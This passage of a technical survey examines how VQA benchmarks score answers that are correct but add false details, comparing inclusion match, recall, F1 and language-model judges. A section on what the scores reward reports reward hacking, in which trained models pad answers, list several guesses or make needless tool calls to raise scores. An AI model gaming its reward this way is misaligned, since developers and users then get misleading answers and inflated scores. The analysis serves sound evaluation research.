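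An annotator then used the question and the reference answer to label 50 responses for each question type in each language as correct or hallucinated. In English, the rule agreed with the annotator on 90 percent of the responses about capitals, 96 percent about countries and 100 percent about official languages, an average of just over 95 percent (143 of 150 responses). In the other four languages, agreement averaged about 88 percent. Most of the errors there were correct answers that the rule rejected because the model had spelled a name differently.

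The English errors were mostly of the opposite kind, with the rule passing wrong answers. One question asks for the capital of Houghton County, and the reference answer is "Houghton". The model answered that Houghton County is in Michigan and that Hancock is its county seat. The rule passed this answer because "Houghton County" contains "Houghton".

This is decent evidence that the rule can judge a core answer in short English responses, but poor evidence about added details, partly because the responses had so few of them. The prompt told the models to give a brief answer and nothing else. When a model did add something, the annotator's reference answer still covered only the core. An annotator who reads the right capital followed by a wrong population has to look up the population to find the error. If the annotator doesn't, both the annotator and the program mark the response correct,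 and the comparison counts that as agreement.

A rule can also agree with careful graders nearly all the time and still miss every partial hallucination. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 30 are partial hallucinations. The graders reject all 30, but inclusion match passes them. If inclusion match also makes 20 mistakes on the other 970 responses, it agrees with the graders on 950 of the 1,000, or 95 percent. The HalluScore results suggest that 30 in 1,000 is a realistic rate for models that answer briefly.

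A better test would report agreement separately for correct answers with true additions and correct answers with false additions. By definition, inclusion match passes every response in both groups as long as the reference answer appears intact.

Datta and colleagues also used the rule to label training examples for programs that detect hallucinations from a model's internal values. The rule labels a correct answer with a false detail as free of hallucinations. This did little damage because their answers were short, but a detector trained on long answers labelled the same way could learn to treat partial hallucinations as normal.

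### Recall and F1 on medical images

Medical VQA shows how recall behaves when models write longer responses. *MC-CoT* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested methods in which a text-only language model helps a vision-language model interpret scans and tissue images. The reference answers were mostly single nouns or short phrases, such as "Lung Cancer". The researchers used recall because they considered a response containing the key words to have focused on the essential information. They also had a language model, DeepSeek-V2, rate each response from 1 to 4 against the reference answer, then converted the ratings to a scale with a maximum of 100.

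The models are old now, but the comparison between the two scores is still useful. These are the averages over three benchmarks for some of the 13 methods in the main comparison:

| Method | Token recall | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MC-CoT | 58.9 | 46.1 |
| QVix | 57.0 | 38.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 alone | 55.4 | 36.9 |
| DDCoT | 51.0 | 39.9 |
| PS-Prompting | 50.4 | 15.6 |

Recall was higher than judged accuracy for all 13 methods, and the two scores ranked the methods differently. DDCoT had the third-lowest recall but the second-highest judged accuracy. In a separate experiment, changing which model summarised the evidence at the end of MC-CoT lowered judged accuracy by 10.4 points but recall by only 0.2.

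The gap between the two columns doesn't measure partial hallucination, partly because the scales differ. PS-Prompting averaged only about 10 out of 100 on one benchmark, so a rating of 1 probably counts as 0. If the steps are even, a rating of 2 counts as 33 and a rating of 3 as 67. The judge gave a 2 to responses that offered several guesses, including a correct one, because the researchers had noticed that models often did this when uncertain, but such a response can have a recall of 100. Recall also gives half marks to "lung infection" when the reference answer is "lung cancer", although a judge might give nothing. Synonyms have the opposite effect, since only a judge can accept a different name for the same disease.

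False details may account for some of the gap, but how much can't be determined from these figures. The rating scale had no separate category for them. A rating of 4 required a response identical to the correct answer, and a rating of 3 required part of the correct answer and nothing wrong. A response with the right diagnosis and an invented second finding fits neither, and the judge would probably have treated it as another response that made several guesses.

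Wei and colleagues recognised that length inflates recall. MC-CoT and DDCoT write out their reasoning before the final answer, so the researchers excluded that reasoning when they calculated recall for those two methods. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that false statements in the reasoning did not affect recall, just as false details in the answer do not.

F1 does take extra words into account, and human ratings suggest it is the best of the simple scores, though not a reliable one. *SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024) had five people rate responses to 300 open-ended medical questions, 100 from each of three benchmarks. The study excluded responses that exactly matched the reference answer, since those are easy to grade. Of the word-matching scores, F1 had the highest average correlation with the human ratings. On two of the benchmarks, however, a language-model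 judge's correlation was higher than the best word-matching score's by 0.15 and 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking.

The errors on one of those two benchmarks, OVQA, resemble the case of the brown and white bird. OVQA's answers share words such as "left", "right" and "fracture", so a response that names the wrong bone can still match most of the reference answer. Kahl and colleagues also point out that a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a response but change almost none of its words.

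ROUGE can mislead in the same way. In the medical tests in *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 23.5 on ROUGE-1 and InstructBLIP scored 6.1. But 34 percent of InstructBLIP's answers were correct, compared with 28 percent of LLaVA's. The paper concludes that such scores typically measure only "shallow similarities" to the reference answer.

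On the third benchmark in the human ratings study, which uses chest X-rays, the word-matching scores did slightly better than the language-model judge, by 0.03 to 0.08. Many of the benchmark's reference answers are comma-separated lists of findings from a fixed set. Kahl and colleagues attribute the result to this format, because findings with distinct names are easy to match. If the reference answer lists every finding that applies, any finding the model adds must be false, so the drop in precision reflects a real error. The reference answer "black and white" is not complete in this way, because it leaves out the bird's orange feet and everything else in the photograph.

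## Why a short reference answer cannot separate false additions from true ones

The false detail about yellow dots and the true one about orange feet tied on every score because the reference answer, "black and white", mentions neither. A cleverer comparison of the same texts could not reliably tell them apart either, because the texts lack the necessary information. The argument has four steps:

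1. A score computed only from the question, the response and the reference answer stays the same whenever those three texts stay the same.
2. Take photographs of two birds that are both mainly black and white. Only the first bird has small yellow dots. The question for each is "What colour is the bird?", and the reference answer for each is "black and white".
3. A model answers "black and white with yellow dots" both times. This is true of the first bird and a partial hallucination about the second.
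4. Both responses get the same score, so any pass mark accepts both or rejects both, and the grader is wrong about one of them.

This conclusion is derived from how such scores work, not taken from a published study. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) made a related observation about scores that compare a caption with human captions but not with the image. In one of their examples, a model describes a woman talking on a phone "while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, while a caption that mentioned only the woman and the phone scored 0.54.

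The argument holds for any method of comparison. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, produces the same numbers for the same text. A language model that grades without access to the image may give different verdicts from run to run, but its chance of accepting the response is the same for both birds.

A judge that sees only the question, the reference answer and the response can still guess from plausibility whether an added detail is true. Suppose the detail is true in 90 percent of the cases where these three texts are the same. The judge will be right most often if it always accepts the detail, but it will then catch none of the false ones. Models also tend to invent plausible details, such as a microwave in a kitchen that has none. A judge that has learned the same associations is likely to accept them.

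### Exceptions

A judge can use world knowledge to rule out some details without seeing the image. If a model adds that someone photographed the bird in 1750, the judge can reject the date because photography did not exist yet.

The questions in Visual-RAG, the source of the yellow-dots example, are a partial exception for the same reason. Wu and colleagues ask about features a species generally has, not about one animal in one photograph. The question names the species, so a judge could use prior knowledge of the species to reject the dots. But Wu and colleagues deliberately chose species with little written description, so a judge will often lack that knowledge.

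A detail can also contradict the reference answer. "Black and white, without a single white feather" is wrong whatever the photograph shows.

Finally, some reference answers are complete lists, like the findings in the chest X-ray benchmark, and any extra item is then an error.

### Three ways out

The argument depends on three assumptions: the reference answer is the same for both birds, the grader cannot see the image, and the score should accept true additions while rejecting false ones. Dropping any one of them avoids the problem, but each option has a drawback.

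If the reference answers described the birds' markings, the answers would differ, and a grader could check the dots. But someone would have to annotate those details, and annotations never cover everything. Rohrbach and colleagues built a fuller reference for photographs by combining labels for 80 kinds of object with the objects that people mentioned in captions. Using either source alone gave hallucination rates that were too high, because the labels missed some objects (they covered dining tables but not coffee tables, for example) and people often left objects out of their captions. Even the combined reference lists only objects, so a grader can't use it to check yellow dots.

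A person or a vision-language model with access to the image can look for the dots directly, but checking each response takes extra work, and the checker can make mistakes. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. For each false object in its descriptions, they asked the same model whether the object was there, and deleted the object if the model answered "No". The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 49 to 36 percent. The share of mentioned objects that were false fell from 14.3 to 9.3 percent, which implies that the check removed only about two in five false objects. The researchers did not ask about the real objects, so the test can't show how many true details the check would have deleted. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an old, small model, and a stronger one should make fewer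 mistakes.

A grader can mark every detail outside the reference answer as an error. A grading prompt in *VisRet* (2025) does this to the yellow dots because they are "not mentioned in reference". The rule is easy to apply and catches every false addition, but it would also reject the orange feet, which are a true detail. *Describe Anything* (2025) reports this problem with a test that compares descriptions of people and objects in videos with reference captions. The model often described gestures and facial expressions correctly, but the test counted them as hallucinations because the captions left them out. The paper warns that such scoring discourages detailed descriptions.

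The rule makes sense if users want only the core answer. But the score then measures whether the model stayed within the reference answer, so researchers shouldn't report it as a hallucination rate.

### One-word and multiple-choice answers

Many benchmarks avoid the problem by asking for a single word, a yes or no, or the letter of an option, which leaves no room for added details. These answers are easy to grade, but they only show whether the model can identify the core answer, not what it adds when it writes freely. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) points out that real applications typically need free-form answers.

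When asked directly, a model can often reject an object that it invented in a description. In an example from Chen, Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 adds a clock to its description of a room but correctly answers "No" when asked about one. A yes-or-no benchmark would record only the correct answer.

Large differences also appear across whole benchmarks. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) asked Gemini 3.6 Flash the same video questions with and without answer options. Two language-model judges compared each free-text answer with the correct option. Separately, another model picked the option closest to each free-text answer. The table shows the percentage correct under each method.

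| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free text, by judge | Free text, matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 and 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 and 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 and 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 and 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 and 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 and 38.0 | 49.3 |

Multiple choice gave the highest score every time. On EgoSchema, most of the gap disappeared when the researchers matched the same free-text answers to options, which means much of it came from the grading rather than from what the model had recognized in the video. Like shortening, matching has the drawback of keeping only the core answer.

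Piercy and colleagues also tested a system that searches a video in several steps before answering. On NExT-QA, it scored 85.5 percent whether it saw the options from the start or only after finishing its search. When it had to write its own answer, the judges accepted about 55 percent. The options therefore seem to have helped it express or select an answer more than find the evidence.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports that the two models it tested in both formats were 25 to 60 points more accurate on multiple choice than on free text. The formats therefore aren't interchangeable, but neither study counted correct answers that also contained a false detail.

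Answer options can also cause errors. *V-FAT* (2026) tests models with text that conflicts with the image. Errors that followed the text or a common association made up 31.9 percent of multiple-choice responses and 17.1 percent of free-text ones. But a third of free-text responses fell into an "Other" category of drifting or unconstrained answers, compared with about 9 percent of multiple-choice responses (calculated by subtraction).

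In another test, *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) removed the correct option from five-choice questions, leaving "None of the above" as the only right answer. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which had scored 73.5 percent on the full benchmark, chose it 0.06 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL chose it 28.9 percent of the time, and random guessing would give 20 percent. Most of the models picked a false description instead of rejecting them all. A benchmark that always includes the right answer can't reveal this. The test doesn't show, however, whether the models would give the same false descriptions when answering in their own words.

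### What the scores reward

Benchmark scores influence which models developers choose and how they train them. Inclusion match and token recall reward listing several guesses. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50 percent to "black and white", 30 percent to "brown and white" and 15 percent to "grey". If those probabilities are accurate, the model will average an inclusion score of 0.5 by giving only the first answer and 0.95 by giving all three. A ranking by inclusion score would therefore place a model that lists all its guesses above one that gives only its most likely answer.

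Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a model raises its score without doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking.

Little direct evidence comes from VQA. The closest studies train models on text questions or other visual tasks, and many measure answer length instead of truth.

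*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. When the reward was token recall, the model filled its answers with irrelevant information. A length penalty shortened the answers, but the model then listed several candidates in each one. Training with a language-model judge as the reward scored 34.7 points higher than recall alone and 19.5 points higher than recall with the penalty. That comparison favours the judge, because the judge and the final grader were both Qwen models with 72 billion parameters.

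*R1-Searcher* (2025) found that an inclusion reward often produced long responses with extraneous information around the correct answer. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes the same behaviour under "exact match", but the reward was probably inclusion match, since strict exact match would have scored those long responses zero. In a more extreme case, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a chemistry model for the share of necessary tool calls it made, without penalising unnecessary ones. The model made 18.3 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97 percent of attempts it used up its allowance without answering.

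F1 discourages padding, and *ZeroSearch* adopted it for that reason. It is unclear whether F1 trains better models than exact match does. *R1-Searcher* got better results with F1, but *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) got worse results. Both found that F1 led to longer output, although the average answer length in the second study differed only slightly (2.85 against 2.42).

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* that exact match and F1 barely penalise claims that go beyond the evidence. In their example, a model correctly answers that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, then adds the construction time and the number of rivets, which the supplied passage doesn't mention. Their argument is too strong for F1 when the reference answer is short. If the reference is just "1889", the first sentence alone scores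 0.25 and the full answer about 0.07. But F1 would fall just as much if the passage had confirmed every added figure.

One remedy is to reduce the F1 reward by an estimate of hallucination risk, calculated from the model's internal values. With this change, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points lower than with the strongest rival system, depending on the underlying model.

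In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The score ignored synonyms, and each extra word gave the model another chance to match a reference label, so it wrote long lists. Length penalties stopped this and lowered performance slightly, from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1. Rewarding explanations preferred by a judge that viewed the video also lowered performance, possibly because the judge's preferences were unreliable. Giving a judge access to the evidence therefore does not guarantee a good reward.

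Even a complete reference helps only if the scoring uses it. *VLM-R1* (2025) trained a vision-language model to find objects in photographs, using a standard detection score as the reward. The scoring program skipped any category that was absent from the photograph, so false detections in those categories did not lower the reward. The model learned to report too many kinds of object, until the researchers added a reward for keeping the number of detections close to the true number.

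Captioning studies come closer to measuring false details. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models before and after training to maximise CIDEr. CIDEr rose for all five, and the share of captions with a false object rose for three, in one case from 8.4 to 13.6 percent. That share stayed the same for one model and fell slightly for another. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that CapRL, a captioning model trained without a reward for correctness, did 1.27 percent worse on a hallucination test than the model it was built from. Rewarding overlap or detail can therefore increase false additions, but doesn't always.

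Penalising only false additions encourages a model to leave out true details too. The grading prompt in *PAIQ* gives a correct answer with no added details a hallucination score of zero and includes an instruction not to penalise brevity. This is reasonable for measuring hallucination, but a model trained only on that score could do well by adding nothing. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), a reward based only on avoiding false objects cut the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from 71.3 to 20.6 percent. A reward that also counted real objects kept it at 70.2 percent.

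The trade-off also appears when researchers check whole claims. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for precision reached 43.1 percent precision and 34.6 percent recall on one benchmark. The version rewarded only for recall reached 36.4 percent precision and 39.9 percent recall. Their F1 scores were 38.4 and 38.1, so F1 would barely distinguish the model that made more false claims from the one that left more out.

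## Language-model judges that compare the response with a reference text

Word matching penalises paraphrases, so many researchers now use a language model to grade responses. This judge usually receives the question, the reference answer, the response and instructions, sometimes with a few graded examples. It writes a verdict in a fixed format, such as "Score: 0.5", and a program extracts the verdicts and averages them.

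A judge can recognise that "ivory" means roughly the same as "white". It can also follow an instruction about added details, which F1 can't. But many judges work from text alone, so they can't check whether a bird has orange feet or yellow dots. How they score such details depends largely on the rules in the prompt, which differ so much that one benchmark may give full marks to a response that gets half marks on another.

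### LAVE and correct answers marked wrong

Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal introduced LAVE, an early judge of this kind, in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) because VQA accuracy rejected too many good answers. To find out why, they collected 400 responses that scored below 0.5 on VQA accuracy even though at least four out of five people had rated them correct. The most common reason, in 34 percent of cases, was that the question had several good answers. In 28 percent, the response was more or less detailed or wordy than the reference answers, and in 21 percent it used a synonym.

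People had accepted every response in this sample, so it can't be used to measure how often a grader accepts a bad answer. Mañas and colleagues counted both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted responses in their full test set of about 22,100. VQA accuracy scored 3,601 responses below 0.5 that people considered correct, and 379 above 0.5 that people considered wrong. Few if any of the 379 can be partial hallucinations, because VQA accuracy gives credit only when the whole response matches an annotator's answer.

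LAVE's prompt contains eight graded examples, followed by the question, the reference answers and the response. The judge writes a short explanation and then a rating *r* of 1 (incorrect), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (correct). A program converts the rating to a score of

(*r* − 1) ÷ 2,

which is 0, 0.5 or 1.

One set of examples covers yes-or-no questions and another covers all other questions. Neither contains a correct answer with a false detail added. In the closest example, the reference answers agree that some people are sitting, and the response is "they are resting". This response gets a 2 because people who are sitting are not always resting. A judge might also give a 2 to the response with the yellow dots, or it might give a 3 because that response contains the whole reference answer.

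Mañas and colleagues also tested whether the judge needed to know what was in the image. Adding a description of the image to the prompt hardly changed the judge's agreement with human ratings (the rank correlation was 0.669 with the description and 0.667 without it, where 1 is perfect). When they checked 100 responses by hand, they needed the image to judge only 12, where the annotators had missed a valid answer.

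Leaving out the image was therefore reasonable for that study's short answers. But a true detail such as the orange feet poses the same problem as a missed valid answer, and long responses probably contain many more such details.

### Half a point off for an unlisted feature

Wu and colleagues designed the Visual-RAG judge to catch added details. To build the benchmark, they had OpenAI's o1 model write questions about features that few photographs of a species show, such as the colour of a grass's anthers. After people filtered and rewrote the questions, a vision-language model helped remove those that were too easy, which left about 1,000.

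Student volunteers then looked through the 200 to 300 photographs of each species, marked the ones that showed the feature and wrote the reference answers. Wu and colleagues kept the 400 questions for which at least one photograph, but fewer than 20 percent, showed the feature. This procedure matters for the grading because each reference answer comes from someone who was looking for one feature and had little reason to write down anything else.

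GPT-4o grades the responses without seeing any photographs. It gives a score from 0 to 1 under these rules:

- A response gets full marks if it contains the key features of the reference answer, in the same or similar words, and no additional guesses.
- If it leaves out a key feature, it gets partial credit. One feature out of two is worth 0.5.
- If it contains features that the reference answer doesn't list, the judge deducts 0.5 and adds the mark "Likely Hallucination".
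- If it contains information unrelated to the question, the judge adds the mark "Redundant" but deducts nothing.

The prompt uses the yellow dots as its example of a likely hallucination. The table applies the rules to several responses about the black and white bird. The bird has orange feet and a rounded tail, but the reference answer includes only "black and white".

| Response to "What colour is the bird?" | Added detail | Score | Mark |
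|---|---|---|---|
| "black and white" | None | 1 | None |
| "black and white with yellow dots" | False | 0.5 | Likely Hallucination |
| "black and white with orange feet" | True | 0.5 | Likely Hallucination |
| "black and white, and its tail is forked" | False | 1 | Redundant |
| "white" | None | 0.5 | None |
| "white with yellow dots" | False | 0 | Likely Hallucination |

The judge penalises the yellow dots, which inclusion match and recall ignore. But it penalises the orange feet just as much, and it does not penalise the forked tail because the question was about colour. In the prompt's example of a redundant detail, the question asks for the shape of a leaf and the response also gives a colour, which the rule does not require to be correct.

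This gap could matter outside biology. Under the same rules, a response that names the right drug but adds the wrong tablet strength could get full marks.

In the table, "black and white with yellow dots" and "white" both get 0.5, so the marks need to appear alongside the scores. The results tables in Visual-RAG contain only average scores, so readers can't work out how often a model added something.

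Counting the "Likely Hallucination" marks would not be enough either, because wrong answers get them too. One graded example in the prompt is about the markings around the eye of a semipalmated plover, a small shorebird. A response that describes only a black line through the eye gets a score of 0 and the mark. To count possible partial hallucinations, a researcher would need to count only the marked responses whose core answer is complete.

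Another graded example leaves it unclear how the deduction combines with partial credit. The reference answer lists black around the plover's eye and a white stripe above it. The response describes a black ring surrounded by a white ring, and it gets 0.5 with the mark. If the judge treats the white ring as an invention and the white stripe as missing, the score under the rules is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The response gets 0.5 only if the judge counts the white ring as the right feature with the wrong shape, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. No written rule covers this case, so a judge has to guess from the example.

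### Judge scores and word recall on Visual-RAG

Wu and colleagues also published ROUGE-1 recall scores. The table compares them with the judge's scores when models were given no photograph and when they were given one photograph that showed the feature. All scores are out of 100, and those with a photograph are averages over five runs.

| Model | Judge, no photo | Recall, no photo | Judge, one photo | Recall, one photo |
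|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 12.0 | 37.7 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4 | 9.7 | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 35.8 | 14.1 | 41.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0 | 14.9 | 43.2 | 26.2 |
| Pixtral | 30.2 | 20.4 | 37.8 | 27.1 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 27.6 | 14.7 | 32.9 | 15.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 26.2 | 17.0 | 38.6 | 18.3 |

Without a photograph, judge scores and recall rank the models in nearly opposite orders (a rank correlation of about −0.8). The three models with the highest judge scores have the lowest recall. Adding a photograph can also move the two scores in opposite directions. Claude's judge score fell by 10 points while its recall rose by 15, and Llama's judge score rose while its recall fell.

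Wu and colleagues warn in the table captions that recall varies greatly with a model's writing style. Paraphrasing could explain the low figures, but length alone doesn't, because extra words can't lower recall.

The judge's score is higher than recall in all 16 comparisons in the table, even though the judge deducts points for unlisted features and recall doesn't. This seems to be mainly because the judge accepts paraphrases and similar colours. These gains hide any deductions for added details, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure false details.

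An average judge score doesn't show which kinds of failure lowered it. Gemini's average fell by 24 points when the model received a photograph. Wu and colleagues suggest that one photograph made the commercial models too cautious, leading to responses such as "I cannot decide", which count as failures. GPT-4o and Claude gave such responses on about 16 percent of questions, which is enough to explain their falls of about 10 points. But Gemini gave them on only 7.4 percent, so caution can explain at most 7.4 points of its fall. The rest could come from wrong answers, incomplete answers or deductions for added features.

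### The same prompt with a different judge

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) later used an extended version of the grading prompt in *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* to compare methods of choosing photographs for a model. They replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-8B, a small text-only model, and used 374 questions instead of 400.

Their version keeps the yellow dots and the 0.5 deduction, but it also uses extra facts that some reference answers give in brackets. The judge uses these facts to check added details and doesn't penalize a response for leaving them out. If the reference answer for the bird were "black and white (feet are orange)", the judge could accept the orange feet and still reject the yellow dots. Adding facts in brackets takes little effort and makes the reference answer fuller, but it helps only with details that someone wrote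 down.

Luo and colleagues also made the rules for colours and patterns more lenient. Dark brown, dark grey and dark purple can count as black, because they may look alike in a photograph, and a stripe can count as a band or a ring. However, the prompt still contains the plover example, which contradicts the stripe rule because the response loses marks for describing a white stripe as a white ring.

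In one example, the question is whether the leaves of burro-weed, a desert shrub, usually have small hairs. The reference answer is "yes". The response says yes and adds that the hairs make the leaves look greyish or whitish-green. It gets full marks and the label "Redundant". A judge without the photographs cannot directly check the colour, so it would presumably also give full marks to a response with the wrong colour.

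These changes make scores from the two studies hard to compare. The five models Luo and colleagues tested have roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters and scored between 51 and 54 without a photograph. GPT-4o scored 47 in the original study. The newer models may contain more information about plants and animals, but the judge, the rules and the set of questions also changed.

One photograph chosen by Luo and colleagues' method raised the average score of the model Ovis2.5-9B from 52.7 to 68.9. This is a large improvement, but as with the earlier results, the average doesn't show how much of it came from more complete answers and how much from fewer invented features.

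### How other judges would grade the yellow dots

Other researchers tell the judge to ignore additions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used text-only questions that models answer from memory to test whether a model that gets a fact wrong can produce the right answer when given its first token. They told their judge, gpt-oss-120b, to accept a response that contains the correct information "alongside extra details". This suits their purpose, because they wanted to know whether the model could recall the fact, but such a judge would also mark "black and white with yellow dots" as correct.

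Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-THEBench*, use three labels for open-ended answers: MATCH, PARTIAL and MISMATCH. Accuracy is

(number of MATCH + 0.5 × number of PARTIAL) ÷ total number of answers.

A judge could reasonably label the response with the yellow dots MATCH, because the core answer is complete, or PARTIAL, because only part of the response is right. If labeled PARTIAL, it gets the same half point as an incomplete answer with that label. Unlike the Visual-RAG judge, this one has no separate mark to distinguish the two.

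A third approach gives the judge a wrong answer to look for. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on realistic images edited to contradict common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom and green at the top. For free-form questions, the judge receives both the true answer and the answer that common sense would suggest, then labels the response "Correct", "Commonsense Error" or "Other Error".

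This lets a text-only judge recognise one specific false statement, however plausible it sounds. If the judge were told that models tend to add yellow dots to this bird, it could check for them too. But researchers have to predict the error, and none of the three labels covers a response that is both correct and partly false. The judge would probably label the response with yellow dots "Correct" because it contains the true answer. FREAK's hallucination rate is the share of responses that give the common-sense answer, so it mostly counts wrong core answers rather than partial hallucinations.

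The table summarises how each judge would probably grade the response.

| Judge | Possible verdicts | Treatment of additions | "black and white with yellow dots" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mañas and colleagues | 1, 2 or 3 | No graded example covers them | 0.5 or 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0 to 1, with marks | Deducts 0.5 for unlisted features | 0.5, Likely Hallucination |
| Luo and colleagues | 0 to 1, with marks | Same, with extra facts in some reference answers | 0.5, Likely Hallucination |
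| Sok and colleagues | True or False | Accepts them | True |
| Huang and colleagues | MATCH, PARTIAL or MISMATCH | Half a point if the judge chooses PARTIAL | 0.5 or 1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Correct or one of two errors | Looks for one expected error | Probably Correct |

Unless the reference material happens to mention the feet, every judge in the table would treat the orange feet just like the yellow dots.

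A judge's rule for treating details that aren't in the reference answer can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, all with a correct core answer. Of these, 30 also contain a false detail relevant to the question, 20 contain a true detail that the reference answer doesn't list, and 50 contain nothing extra. A judge that accepts additions gives the model 100 percent. One that deducts half a point from a response with an unlisted detail gives it 75 percent, and one that rejects any such response gives it 50 percent. None of these scores matches the share of responses without a false detail, which is 70 percent.

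A separate hallucination score, like the one in the PAIQ prompt, would at least prevent a false addition from looking like an omission. The two accuracy figures in S-EMBER, the smart-glasses benchmark, serve a similar purpose.

### Agreement with human graders

Published checks suggest that these judges are fairly good at recognising a correct core answer. Wu and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's grades by hand and found 94 percent accurate. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 88 to 97 percent. The check covered only GPT-4o with the original prompt, so it doesn't show how well Qwen3-8B grades with the extended one.

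More importantly, the 94 percent covers all the grades together, and the study doesn't report a separate figure for the "Likely Hallucination" mark. As with inclusion match, overall agreement could be high even if many decisions about added details were wrong.

Sok and colleagues checked their judge against one researcher's labels for 200 responses in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The judge agreed with 93 percent of the labels. It rejected 13 responses that the researcher considered correct and accepted only one that the researcher considered wrong.

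However, the researcher followed the same rule as the judge, which was to count a response as correct if it contained the right answer, even if it added a false detail. The 93 percent agreement therefore can't show whether the judge notices false details. The figure also depends on whether responses that give only the year count as correct when the reference answer is a full date. Five of the disagreements were about such responses, and agreement rises to 95.5 percent if they count as wrong.

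In three other disagreements, the judge rejected a correct answer followed by other names, although it had been instructed to accept extra details. For example, it rejected "United Kingdom and Ireland" when the reference answer was "United Kingdom". Rejecting that response might be better for finding partial hallucinations, since the reference answer doesn't include Ireland.

Huang and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 300 cases, and the two accuracy figures for final answers differed by less than 1 percent. This small difference does not show that the judge and the experts agreed on individual answers, because opposite errors cancel out. If the judge wrongly accepted 15 answers and wrongly rejected another 15, the figures would be equal even though 10 percent of its verdicts were wrong. The figures would also match if the judge missed some false details and penalised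 the same number of true ones.

The human ratings that Mañas and colleagues collected come closest to a proper test of added details. Five people rated each response after seeing the image but not the reference answers, so they could have noticed a false detail. The judge had the reference answers but no image. The best version of LAVE, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for VQA accuracy. But the models in that study mostly gave short answers, so there were probably few added details to notice. The raters also disagreed with one another fairly often (their agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect), partly because many questions and answers were ambiguous.

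### Sensitivity to the prompt

The grading can also change with the examples and instructions in the prompt. When Mañas and colleagues reduced the number of graded examples from eight to one, the correlation between their Flan-T5 judge's ratings and human ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.59. When they stopped asking the judge for an explanation before the rating, the correlation for one model's answers fell from 0.68 to 0.59 on a benchmark with ten reference answers per question, but rose from 0.62 to 0.64 on a benchmark with only one.

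A judge may not follow a rule even when it is explicit. LAVE sometimes accepted answers such as "tile" to the question "Is the floor made of wood?", although the human raters marked them wrong. The researchers added an instruction, partly in capital letters, that only "yes" or "no" can be correct for such a question. This instruction improved the results only slightly, and only with GPT-3.5.

Current models follow instructions much better than older ones such as Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, but gpt-oss-120b still rejected three answers against its instructions, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared. Applying the Visual-RAG rules is harder than making a yes-or-no check, because the judge has to decide whether an added detail is a "feature", which loses the answer half a point, or "irrelevant information", which carries no penalty. The orange feet could arguably be either, since they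 involve a colour, but someone who asks for the colour of a bird usually means its feathers.

To measure how much the prompt's wording affects the grades, researchers could grade the same responses several times with slightly different prompts and count how often the "Likely Hallucination" mark changes. The average score is less informative because it stays the same when a deduction disappears from one response and appears on another.

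### How often the hallucination mark is right

Even a judge that follows the rules perfectly will mark many true details as likely hallucinations. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers, and 200 of them contain one relevant detail that the reference answer doesn't list. If 50 of those details are false, the judge catches all 50 but also marks 150 true ones. The share of marks that are right is

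false unlisted details ÷ all unlisted details = 50 ÷ 200 = 25 percent.

Now suppose a better model adds as many details but gets only 10 wrong. The judge still marks 200 responses and deducts 100 points in total, so the better model's score doesn't improve. The number of marks therefore measures how much a model adds, but is a poor measure of how much of that is false.

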